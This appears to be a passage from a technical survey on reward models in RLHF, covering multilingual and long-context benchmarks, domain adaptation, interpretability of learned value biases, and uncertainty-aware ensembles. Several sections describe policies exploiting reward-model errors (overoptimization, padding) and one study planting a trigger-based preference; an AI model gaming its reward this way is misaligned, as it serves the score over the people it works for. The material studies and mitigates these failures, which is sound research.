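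A reward model trained on another language sometimes worked better than one trained on the policy's own language. Wu's group suggests that using another language's reward model protects against overoptimization. If a Spanish reward model overrates certain Spanish phrases, a Spanish policy can learn to repeat them. An English reward model may overrate certain English phrases, but a Spanish policy rarely writes those. When the group predicted the reward models' scores from word counts alone, the counts explained 65% of the variation when a reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another. The difference fits the explanation but is too small to be strong evidence for it.

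Reward models' accuracy on the new language barely predicted how they ranked by usefulness for improving policies. The Vietnamese model, for example, was barely more accurate on Vietnamese summaries than always guessing the more common label, yet it was useful. English reward models were generally a good choice. All six languages have fairly large amounts of text available, and the researchers expect less success where good answers depend on local culture.

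### Differences between languages

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda et al., 2024) measures how much accuracy reward models lose outside English. It uses RewardBench prompts translated into 23 languages, leaving out those that didn't translate well. On average, generative reward models scored about 3% lower than in English, and scalar and implicit models more than 8% lower. The table shows the range across languages for one strong model of each type.

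| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, generative | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B, scalar | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) |
| Tulu 2 13B, implicit | 57.5% (Persian) | 73.6% (German) |

The comparison doesn't show that generating a verdict makes a model more robust, because many of the generative models were much larger and may have had better multilingual training.

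The ten best models lost the least on reasoning questions, 2.3 points on average, compared with about 6 in each of the other categories. The scalar model in the table lost 20.8 points on ordinary chat. A mathematical error is still an error after translation, whereas judging a chat response depends more on its wording.

A model's average accuracy can also hide how often its choices change between languages. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B (76.6% vs. 71.8%), but Llama's choices in other languages matched its English choices more often.

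Better translations raised scores by 1 to 3 points, so some of the gap comes from the quality of the test's translations. After the researchers corrected the data, native speakers agreed with 94% to 98% of the labels they checked in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish. The benchmark doesn't test whether people in different cultures prefer different answers, a question closer to the differences between users covered earlier.

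### Long documents and agents' actions

A reward model may also have to judge a response against a very long prompt. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests this with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. The model gets a question, a long context and several responses, and must pick or rank the best ones. The labels come from automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference summary, rather than from people. The table shows accuracy on pairs of responses.

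| Judge | 4K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 74.9% | 32.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 61.4% | 64.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 56.5% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.9% | 23.4% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, LongRM training | 60.3% | 53.3% | 87.0% |

The paper says that strong reward models score below 50% once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens, but some judges in the table don't. A score far below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a judge prefers worse responses, because judges often failed to give a verdict in the required format. Some judges scored highest on the longest contexts, so the questions there may be easier.

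LongRM's training has two stages:

1. Find the passages that matter for a question, and have a strong model judge the responses from those alone. Then put the other passages back, so that the judge in training has to find the relevant ones itself.
2. Have several models score each response separately. Use their scores to collect explanations that fit the verdict and others that don't, and train the judge to prefer the first kind with a variant of DPO.

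This training lowered Qwen3 8B's score on RewardBench, which uses short prompts, from 81.5 to 78.1. Another judge, with 7 billion parameters, kept its score of about 84. Scalar models trained on similar data gained only about 2 points on long contexts.

Tang and colleagues also report that their 8-billion-parameter judge matches Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the full benchmark, which includes ranking up to four responses, their judge scored 43.9 and Gemini scored 40.9. Random answers would score 37.5, so matching Gemini here doesn't show that a judge is reliable.

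Reward models for agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, have to judge a *trajectory*, the whole series of messages, tool calls and results. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, test whether reward models can recognize the better of two trajectories in four situations: refusing unsafe requests, noticing that the available tools can't help, planning complex tasks and recovering from errors. In some pairs, the worse trajectory is a real attempt by another model. In others, it is a good trajectory that a program or a language model has altered, sometimes only slightly. All three kinds of evaluator they tested had difficulty, and performance fell sharply on long trajectories. Longer trajectories may also involve harder tasks, so length may not be the only cause.

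### Adapting to a new domain without new labels

Developers often have many prompts and responses from a new domain but no preference labels for them. DIAL, the method that Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose, combines this unlabeled *target* data with labeled pairs from a *source* domain. It trains the language model on two losses at once:

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + W(source, target).

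The first is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the source pairs. The second, W, is the *Wasserstein distance* between the two domains' hidden states, the smallest average distance one set of states would have to move to match the other. If hidden states were single numbers, 0 and 1 in the source domain and 4 and 5 in the target domain, W would be 4.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so an extra output layer called the *critic* estimates the distance. The critic learns to give source responses high values and target responses low ones, with a limit on how steeply its output can change. The difference between the average source value and the average target value is the estimate of W. The language model learns to shrink that difference, and the two keep training against each other. Once the hidden states from the two domains are similar, what the scoring layer learned from the source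 pairs should also apply to the target.

The test used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. "Text loss" is Yang and colleagues' method, described in the section on losses. The last column shows the results of training on target labels.

| Source → target | Plain | Text loss | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 61% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal rewrites → original Reddit posts | 67% | 65% | 70% | 73% |
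| 10 safety examples → full dataset | 84% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Essay fragments → full essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well as training on target labels across languages, where the content stayed the same. On full essays it closed only a small part of the gap, probably because judging an essay requires more than judging its parts. The text loss had helped on unfamiliar data in tests by Yang and colleagues, but here it lowered accuracy in three of the four settings.

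Matching the two domains can also produce the wrong ranking. In the example with single numbers, suppose 1 and 5 are the good responses. Moving 5 to 1 and 4 to 0 reduces W to zero and ranks the target responses correctly. Moving 5 to 0 and 4 to 1 also reduces W to zero, but puts every target pair in the wrong order. Without target labels, neither loss can distinguish the two solutions.

Wu and Choudhury give an example in which a model could align the source and target domains and still fail in the target. The task is to pick the odd one out, which is a vegetable among fruits in the source domain and a fruit among vegetables in the target domain. The model could learn "not a fruit", a rule that is always right in the source and always wrong in the target. The paper also proves that a small distance between the domains limits the target error, but such a guarantee holds only if responses that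 look alike in the two domains deserve the same ranking.

The researchers recommend more varied target data, which makes a rule like "not a fruit" harder to keep. Developers can also set aside a small labeled sample of target pairs for testing, where a reversed ranking would produce accuracy well below 50%.

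## Looking inside a reward model for the preferences it has learned

Benchmarks reveal only the preferences that their pairs test. If no pair contrasts an answer that praises independence with one that praises friendship, a reward model's accuracy does not show which answer the model would score higher. Researchers have started to look for such preferences by examining the model's scores and hidden states directly.

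### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced *exhaustive token search*:

1. Ask a question that calls for a value judgment and a short answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Score every token in the model's vocabulary as the response. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.
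3. Sort the tokens by score and read the top and bottom of the list.

The search covers every one-token answer, so the result doesn't depend on which responses a policy happens to write.

The study covered ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Llama 3 or Gemma 2. Two models from the same developer ranked tokens very differently. The one built on Gemma had "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first and "opportunity" and "discovery" high, and its lowest tokens were mostly fragments of code.

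The team also had the models rank about 7,500 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website whose visitors choose between them two at a time. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.55, which means they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. The average correlation between a model and the website's visitors was 0.29, which means they agreed on about 65% of pairs.

Reward models built on the same base model tended to give similar lists. But the three Gemma models with 27 billion parameters were also the largest of the ten and the highest on the RewardBench leaderboard, so this comparison can't clearly separate the effects of base model, size and benchmark rank.

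### Framing, common words and identity groups

Christian and colleagues also asked for the best and the worst thing ever, and compared the models' scores for each word with published ratings of how positive or negative the word is. For the best thing, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but in only five of the models individually. Some answers, such as "depends", scored well on both questions, so the scores for "worst" were not simply the reverse of the scores for "best".

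The researchers suggest that asking labelers only which response is better may make reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses. They didn't test this by training a model on labels for the worse response.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This could be because positive words are more common in English, so the team repeated the analysis while controlling for each word's sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models favored common words.

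| Question | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment seems to explain most of the effect for the "best" question, but not for the "worst" question. Base models give common words high probabilities, so a reward model may keep some of this preference from pretraining.

The most troubling results concern identity groups. EloEverything's visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The models also ranked "Human sexual activity" about 5,900th, compared with 45th among visitors. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures along with the words, but these gaps are very large.

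Christian's group thinks safety training may be responsible. If words for minority groups appear mostly in rejected responses, a reward model can learn to penalize the words themselves. A search for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens gives some support for this. "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. A model that only rated the group badly should score the word highly as an answer to "worst", so low scores on both are consistent with a penalty for mentioning the group at all. A policy trained on such scores could learn to avoid the subject. However, the researchers didn't trace the penalty to particular training pairs.

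### Values inherited from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up on the difference between "love" and "freedom". They used a word list from psychology that separates words about individual goals (*agency*), such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", from words about relationships (*communion*), such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

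Ten leading reward models scored these words as answers to 54 variations of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. On the positive questions, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. On the negative questions, both differences reversed, as they should if the scores reflect what the models treat as good.

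The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks followed a normal distribution, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap a great deal. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. The Llama models also had more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33.

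A second word list covered five moral values. On positive questions, Llama models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma models did, while Gemma models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on negative questions. Llama models ranked authority words higher for both "best" and "worst", so this result may reflect a general tendency to score those words highly rather than a preference for authority.

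The same split was present before any preference training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. Llama favored agency and Gemma favored communion, in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions.

The researchers then looked for the largest differences between the two models' answers, without choosing the words in advance. As in the section on DPO, the log ratio of two models' probabilities can serve as a reward, here one that would turn Gemma into Llama. But the log ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write, so they multiplied it by the average probability:

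score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. If Gemma gives a word 10% and Llama gives it 40%, the score is 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.35. A stray symbol with probabilities of one in a billion and one in ten million has a larger log ratio, 4.6, but its score is almost zero.

"Freedom" scored highest among the 85,517 shared tokens on the "greatest thing" question, and "Love" scored second to last, just above a formatting marker. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap usually grew with model size. Larger models may put more of their probability on a favorite answer, which would widen the gap under this formula.

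### How much preference data removes the difference

To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the small instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, using the same preference pairs, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps.

When the two models were trained on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork AI's dataset, the gap between them was widest in the first saved copy and narrowed over the first four. The Gemma model's scores rose for words such as "choice", and the Llama model's rose for words such as "families". The ranks stabilized after about a third of the training, and further training on the same pairs didn't remove the remaining gap.

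| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | A gap remained |
| Llama and Gemma | about 106,000 | The gap was much smaller |
| Qwen and either of the others | up to about 106,000 | The gap did not close |
| Llama and Gemma, with regularized hidden states | more than 630,000 | A large gap remained |

The Qwen model favored communion even more than the Gemma model did, and its preference may have grown during training. The figure of about 100,000 pairs therefore applies only to two base models and two values.

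The regularized models in the last row came from Yang and colleagues, whose method preserves the base model's ability to write text while it learns to score. This could plausibly preserve the base model's values too, but the comparison doesn't show whether regularization is the cause, because nobody trained matching models on the same 630,000 pairs without it.

The controlled runs are strong evidence that the base model affects the scores, since the base model was the only thing that differed. They are weaker evidence about how hard the effect is to remove, because they used LoRA, and training the whole network might change more of what the reward model inherited.

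### Breaking a score into features

Token search shows which words score highly but not what inside the model produces the scores. Several methods look for this with sparse autoencoders, the small networks that Movva and colleagues used to describe preference datasets. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build one into the reward model. Their method, SARM, works as follows:

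1. Train a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, taken at the end of each sentence. In the 8-billion-parameter version it learns 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once.
2. Remove the layers above it, and compute the reward as the sum of each feature's strength times a learned weight.
3. Train the weights and the remaining language model layers on preference pairs, keeping the autoencoder fixed.
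4. Have GPT-4o read the texts that activate each feature and describe what they have in common.

One feature, which GPT-4o linked to calculations and programming, has a weight of 0.0008. If its strength in a response is 50, it adds 0.04 to the reward. Doubling the weight would add another 0.04 and would not change the reward of any response without the feature.

In SARM, changing a feature's weight therefore changes the score. Zhang's group reports that changing the weights of safety features shifted the rewards on the targeted data and had little effect elsewhere. However, the feature descriptions are based on correlation. Two of the three example texts for the calculation feature end with a boxed answer, so the feature might partly represent layout. Scoring the same calculation with and without the box would help distinguish calculation from layout.

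Other methods provide less evidence about causes. *SparseRM* (2025) selects features of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that distinguish preferred from rejected answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, these include features labeled "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Negation or disagreement". Such features correlate with the preferred answers, but changing them might not change a score. A feature for negation could help on this test simply because correct answers often deny a popular belief.

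*IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function, then uses a sparse autoencoder to split each score into contributions from separate features. The autoencoder's training loss puts extra weight on errors that would affect the score, so that the contributions add up closely to it. The breakdown alone doesn't show what would happen if a feature changed.

*SAFER* (2025) finds safety features in a reward model and tests them by corrupting or cleaning preference data selected using those features. Because this test changes the training data and not the features, it can show whether the features help identify the pairs from which a reward model learns safety, but not whether a trained model's score depends on the features.

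### Contributions and causes can disagree

*reward-lens* compares the two kinds of evidence directly. A linear scoring layer makes the score an exact sum of contributions from the network's components. The library tests which components the score depends on by using *activation patching*, which replaces a component's output for one response in a pair with its output for the other and measures the change in score.

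In one pair scored by Skywork AI's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the final layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing part of the first layer's output changed the score by 30.3 points. Every later layer builds on the first, while other components can make up for a change near the end. Across three pairs, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for this model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Three pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a large contribution doesn't guarantee a large effect.

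The library also adds directions for particular concepts to the hidden state. Adding the "agreement" direction raised the Skywork model's score by about 1 point per unit, which is a causal effect of that direction. Adding "confidence" or "hedging" also raised the score, even though the two should be near opposites. In a separate test with two pairs of texts, the same model scored flattering responses much lower. The directions may share something more general than their names suggest, so researchers need to check them against edited text.

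### Rewriting a response to explain a preference

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) change the response instead of the hidden state. GPT-4o rewrites each response in a pair 15 times, once for each quality on a list that includes clarity, harmlessness and relevance. Each rewrite makes the higher-scoring response worse on that quality or the lower-scoring response better on it. The reward model then compares each rewrite with the other response in the original pair.

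In one example, a student asks for advice about exams. GPT-4o first rewrites the preferred answer to be vague, which lowers that answer's score but leaves it above the other answer's. A rewrite that encourages cheating flips the preference, so the other answer scores higher. The researchers measure how often changing each quality flips the preference, and call this the *preference flip rate*.

They tested this on three reward models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. One was trained on harmlessness data. As expected, its preferences on prompts from that dataset were particularly sensitive to harmful content. For one pair of responses about tracing a phone number's owner, this model changed its choice when rewrites added private information. An otherwise identical model trained on other data changed its choice for reasons such as tone and assertiveness. Both models had preferred the safe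 response before the rewrites, so their accuracy on that pair would not have shown this difference.

The method also showed that the three small models often scored an evasive reply higher after GPT-4o made it ruder by inserting "the hell". Across 110 pairs with this change, they scored the ruder version higher in 51% to 75% of cases. Two stronger models with 8 billion parameters did so in 30% and 15%.

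These rewrites change the scores, which is causal evidence that the text affects the scores. It is less certain that the named quality is responsible, because GPT-4o is told to make the response better or worse overall than the other one, as well as to change that quality. A rewrite for clarity may therefore also alter accuracy.

### From one word to a full response

Reward models are trained on full responses, so a single word is out of distribution. Its score may depend on both the word's meaning and how the model handles an unusually short answer.

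In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues looked for longer high-scoring answers by starting with filler text and repeatedly swapping tokens, using gradients to find swaps likely to raise the score. They ran this search on the small Gemma model that favored "love". Many of the highest-scoring answers were ungrammatical. Some still mentioned love, while others said that the question was subjective.

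The search also showed how much formatting can matter. "LOVE" scored about 4.6 on its own and 9.0 between the markers for bold text, a much larger gap than the 0.7 between "LOVE" and "miracle". The layout of a long response could easily affect its score more than the reward model's preference for one value over another.

The 2026 paper cites these searches as preliminary evidence that its results extend to longer text. They support the idea that a reward model can still favor a word when it appears in a longer string, but they don't test the difference between Llama and Gemma reward models, because the published searches used only one Gemma model. A better test would use ordinary responses. Researchers could write two answers to a question about a career change, one stressing independence and the other family, and have people check that they match in quality and length. If the Llama and Gemma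 reward models still disagreed in the predicted direction, the result would apply to the kind of text that policies write.

### From reward scores to a policy's values

Neither study by Christian and colleagues trained a policy on the rewards. In theory, even a small preference could matter, because the formula for the best policy amplifies differences in reward. With β at 0.1, scoring "freedom" 0.1 higher than "love" would multiply the odds of "freedom" over "love" by 2.7.

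A reward model tends to train a policy more effectively when both start from the same base model. But if both inherited the same preference from that base model, the reward would strengthen a preference that the KL penalty already helps to preserve.

Actual training may transmit much less of a preference than the formula predicts. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) planted a preference for a distinctive kind of response when a document contained a trigger. The trigger raised the reward model's score for that response by 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another. In the final policy, the effects were about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17% to 23% as large. These percentages depend on how the researchers scaled the two measures, and a planted trigger differs from a broad value such as independence, so they don't give a general rate at which preferences pass from reward model to policy.

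Policies with different base models also provide some evidence. Christian and colleagues cite work by Murthy and colleagues, who tracked value trade-offs in language models through RLHF. Differences between base models were largest at the start and narrowed without disappearing. However, the policies also inherited values from their base models, so this doesn't show how much of the differences came from the reward models.

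To isolate the reward model's effect, researchers have to keep everything else the same. *BiasReducer* (2026) does this to test a correction for bias, training pairs of policies from the same starting point with the same prompts, KL penalty and schedule, and changing only the reward model's scoring layer. To study inherited values, researchers could train policies with Llama and Gemma reward models that were themselves trained on the same preference pairs, then compare the policies' full answers to open-ended questions. Comparing only the most probable first word wouldn't be enough, because when Christian's group examined fine-tuned models this way in 2025, the top results were mostly words like "The" and "A".

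## Estimating how uncertain a reward model is

A reward model can give a high score to a response unlike anything in its training data, and the score alone doesn't show how reliable it is. An uncertainty estimate gives the score a margin of error. Developers can use this to choose which pairs of responses to send to labelers, or to reduce how much uncertain scores influence a policy.

### Two reasons for a prediction near 50%

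A reward model may predict a 50% chance that a labeler will prefer response A to response B because labelers are evenly split. This noise in people's choices is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which more labels would not reduce. The model may also predict 50% because it had too little relevant data to learn which response people prefer. That is *epistemic uncertainty*, which more data could reduce.

The prediction is the same in both cases, but several reward models trained on the same data can help distinguish them:

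| Situation | Three models' predictions | Average | Variance from noise | Variance from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers are split | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Too little data | 10%, 50%, 90% | 50% | 0.14 | 0.11 |

A choice with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). The noise column averages this over the three models, and the last column is the variance of their predictions. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, gives this breakdown. It also points out that the standard Bradley–Terry model puts all the noise in people's choices and treats the reward as a fixed number, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic.

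### Choosing between responses with three reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same responses, and each model is a *member*. In this example, a score is how much higher a member rates a response than a fixed reference response.

| Response | Member scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 1.9 |
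| B | 4.5, 1.0, 3.0 | 2.83 | 1.76 | 1.08 | 1.0 |

Choosing by the mean gives B, while choosing by the minimum or by the mean minus one standard deviation gives A. The two cautious rules help if the 4.5 is a mistake, but they give up a better response if it isn't.

The reference response matters because the Bradley–Terry loss leaves each member's zero point arbitrary. Suppose we add 5 to all of the second member's scores. It still scores A 1.1 higher than B, but A's scores are now 2.0, 7.1 and 1.9, and B's are 4.5, 6.0 and 3.0. Both cautious rules switch to B, although every member still ranks the two responses as before.

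Developers can remove these offsets by subtracting each member's score for the same reference response. Subtracting each member's average score for the prompt also works if there are many responses. With only A and B, it would give both responses the same standard deviation and hide that the members disagree mainly about B. *RewardUQ* instead trains its ensembles with the centering penalty described in the section on losses.

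Offsets also make disagreement between raw scores hard to interpret. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their scores for one factual answer about Superman's creators varied widely. Some of that spread may come from different zero points rather than from differences in how the models score answers relative to each other.

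### What each method costs and captures

| Method | Cost of scoring a response | Uncertainty it can capture |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | A pass through every model | Effects of random starting weights, data order and, if it varies, pretraining |
| LoRA adapters | A pass per adapter, with one shared copy of the base model | Different ways of fine-tuning the same base model |
| Scoring heads | One pass, plus a small network per head | Different ways of scoring the same hidden states |
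| Laplace approximation | One pass, plus a matrix calculation | Properties that the training pairs rarely tested |
| Predicted mean and variance | One pass | Noise and disagreement in the labels |

A full ensemble of five models also takes five training runs. *RewardUQ* instead used 20 small heads or eight LoRA adapters. It had an optional penalty on each head for moving away from its own random starting weights, to keep the heads from becoming too alike. *UMM-RM* (2025), in its review of earlier work, reports that adapter ensembles were better than linear heads at preventing policies from exploiting errors in the reward. A plausible reason is that the heads share frozen hidden states, so none of them can use information those states leave out.

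The *Laplace approximation* uses a single model. It estimates how much the weights of the scoring layer could change and still fit the training pairs about as well. For a response with hidden state z, the uncertainty in the version that *RewardUQ* tested is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ ddᵀ.

In this formula, d is the difference between the two hidden states in a training pair, and λ sets how strongly training pulls the weights toward zero. Suppose hidden states have two numbers, λ is 1, and 100 training pairs differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. H then has 101 and 1 on its diagonal. The uncertainty is about 0.1 for a response with hidden state (1, 0) and 1 for a response with (0, 1), because no training pair differed in the second number. The method misses errors in how the language model represents a response, because it treats the hidden states as correct.

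A reward model that predicts a mean and a variance, like those in the section on several kinds of preference, learns the variance from noise in the labels. Its loss doesn't require a high variance for unfamiliar responses, so it can score one wrongly and still predict a low variance.

The same concern applies to methods that predict a range of ratings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to predict several points in the distribution of ratings, then uses held-out ratings to set intervals wide enough to contain a chosen share, such as 90%. On the half of the HelpSteer test set where each method was most confident, the model's average squared error was 0.387, versus 0.433 for a full ensemble.

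The 90% guarantee assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, but this stops being true as a policy changes. According to the paper's abstract, the method reduces exploitation of the reward, but the published results cover only fixed datasets.

### Ensembles against overoptimization

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of combining the scores of several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. It measured the results with a gold reward model. An ensemble almost always worked better than a single reward model.

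With best-of-N, the minimum and the variance penalty led to no overoptimization with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The mean led to overoptimization when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty.

Ensembles help when their members make different mistakes. If a policy finds a phrase that only one member overrates, the other members' scores limit how much the mean rises. Taking the minimum removes the phrase's benefit entirely unless every member overrates it. The variance penalty also lowers the reward because the members disagree.

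*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested an ensemble that needs less compute because its three linear heads share one 1.3-billion-parameter model. In PPO runs scored by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the three heads also reduced overoptimization compared with a single reward model. This result supports trying heads first, but the experiment used small models from an older family, so it doesn't show that heads are enough for current policies.

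*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that training a policy on one reward model may not improve its score under another reward model trained on the same data. Ensembles of reward models reduced this problem, and they generalized better when their members were pretrained with different random seeds than when only the fine-tuning seed differed.

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model probably tend to make the same mistakes because they start with the same knowledge and hidden states. Pretraining each one separately makes some of their mistakes differ, but it costs far more, and few developers could pretrain a large model more than once.

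Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds shared errors that policies learned to exploit. Suppose all three members overrate padding and score a padded response C at 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9. Its mean is 5.0, its standard deviation is 0.1 and its minimum is 4.9, so C beats A and B under every rule. Members can therefore agree on a score that is wrong. If the preference data favors padding, adding more members trained on it won't help.

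### Averaging weights instead of scores

WARM (weight averaged reward models), which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the need to run an ensemble. Developers train several reward models in different ways, then average their corresponding weights to get a single model. Scoring then takes no more compute than with one ordinary reward model.

Averaging the weights of linear scoring layers applied to the same hidden state gives the same result as averaging their scores. Take the hidden state (0.5, −1, 2) from the section on losses. Weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) give a score of 1.2, and weights of (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) give 0.1. The average weights, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), give 0.65, which is also the average score. In a full transformer the two results can differ, because the layers aren't linear.

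*UMM-RM* credits WARM with making reward models more reliable on out-of-distribution data. Averaging the models' weights can cancel quirks that appear in only some of them. But the merged model gives a single score, which doesn't show how much the original models disagreed, so developers can't use it to find responses with uncertain scores or to apply a variance penalty. The models also normally need to start from the same pretrained weights, because separately pretrained networks can store the same ability in different places. This rules out combining separately pretrained models, the kind of variation that helped most in Eisenstein's experiments.

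### Checking whether the uncertainty is accurate

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it tends to be large when the reward model is wrong. *RewardUQ* checks this with several measures, including the calibration error that LeVine's group used in its tests on translated summaries.

Another test covers the upper and lower limits on each predicted probability. In the example with three members, the means imply a 70% chance that people prefer B to A. With a range of one standard deviation around each mean, the highest probability compares B's upper limit with A's lower one:

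σ(4.59 − 1.90) = 94%.

The lowest probability is σ(1.08 − 2.10) = 26%. The *bound calibration error* measures how far people's actual preference rates fall outside such limits. If people choose a response 55% of the time in cases where the lower limit averages 60%, the limit is 5 points too high.

A model could pass this test by always giving a range from 0% to 100%. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts a prediction as confident if the score ranges of the two responses don't overlap, and ranks models by

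(confident and right) / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − (confident and wrong) / (wrong + 0.2 × right).

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 pairs, 40 of them confidently, and wrong on the other 20, four of them confidently. Its score is 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37. If it were confident about ten of the wrong pairs instead of four, the score would fall to 0.20.

The study tested ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, the Laplace approximation and *dropout*. Dropout here means switching off random parts of a DPO model's last hidden state and measuring how much its implicit rewards change. The study trained the methods on three preference datasets, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork AI's reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, and tested them on RewardBench.

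No method was best in every setting, and the results depended most on the model's size and earlier training. Ensembles of heads and the Laplace approximation, which keep the base model frozen, did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model than from an ordinary Qwen3 model. With ordinary Qwen3 models, adapters and dropout did better because they also train the language model. The Laplace approximation had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when the training data was UltraFeedback.

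Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank with size, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in the larger models. Calibration errors were mostly below 10 points for all methods, but the limits from the ensemble of heads became much less accurate on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

These results support starting from a good reward model, but they don't fully separate better uncertainty estimates from better accuracy. The ranking score depends on both, and the Skywork models had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs. Small heads on a frozen Skywork model also can't reveal errors the model learned from those pairs, because every head receives the same hidden states. *RewardUQ* didn't train policies, so it's unclear whether the highest-ranked methods would best prevent overoptimization.

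### One formula for cautious scoring

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean, minimum and variance-penalty rules from a distribution of possible rewards for each response.

They imagine an opponent who can change the probabilities of those rewards to make the average as low as possible. The opponent pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the original ones. The lowest total of average reward plus cost is

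−β log(average of e^(−r/β)).

When β is very large, changing the probabilities costs too much, and the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, the opponent can put all the probability on the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

μ − σ²/(2β),

which is a variance penalty. The table applies both formulas to the earlier example.

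| β | A, full formula | B, full formula | B, normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.73 | 2.68 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.29 |
| 0.1 | 1.97 | 1.11 | −12.58 |

With the full formula, B wins when β is 10 and A wins at the two smaller values. When β is 0.1, the normal formula gives B a score of −12.58, far below 1.0, the lowest score from any ensemble member. Hahami and colleagues warn that the normal formula can be too pessimistic when β is small. They still recommend it for small ensembles, because a few members aren't enough to estimate the detailed shape of the distribution. But the formula depends directly on the variance, and with five members the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

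The paper suggests using the same β as in the policy's KL penalty so that developers have one less setting to choose. It notes that the two values don't have to match, so the theory doesn't determine how cautious to be.

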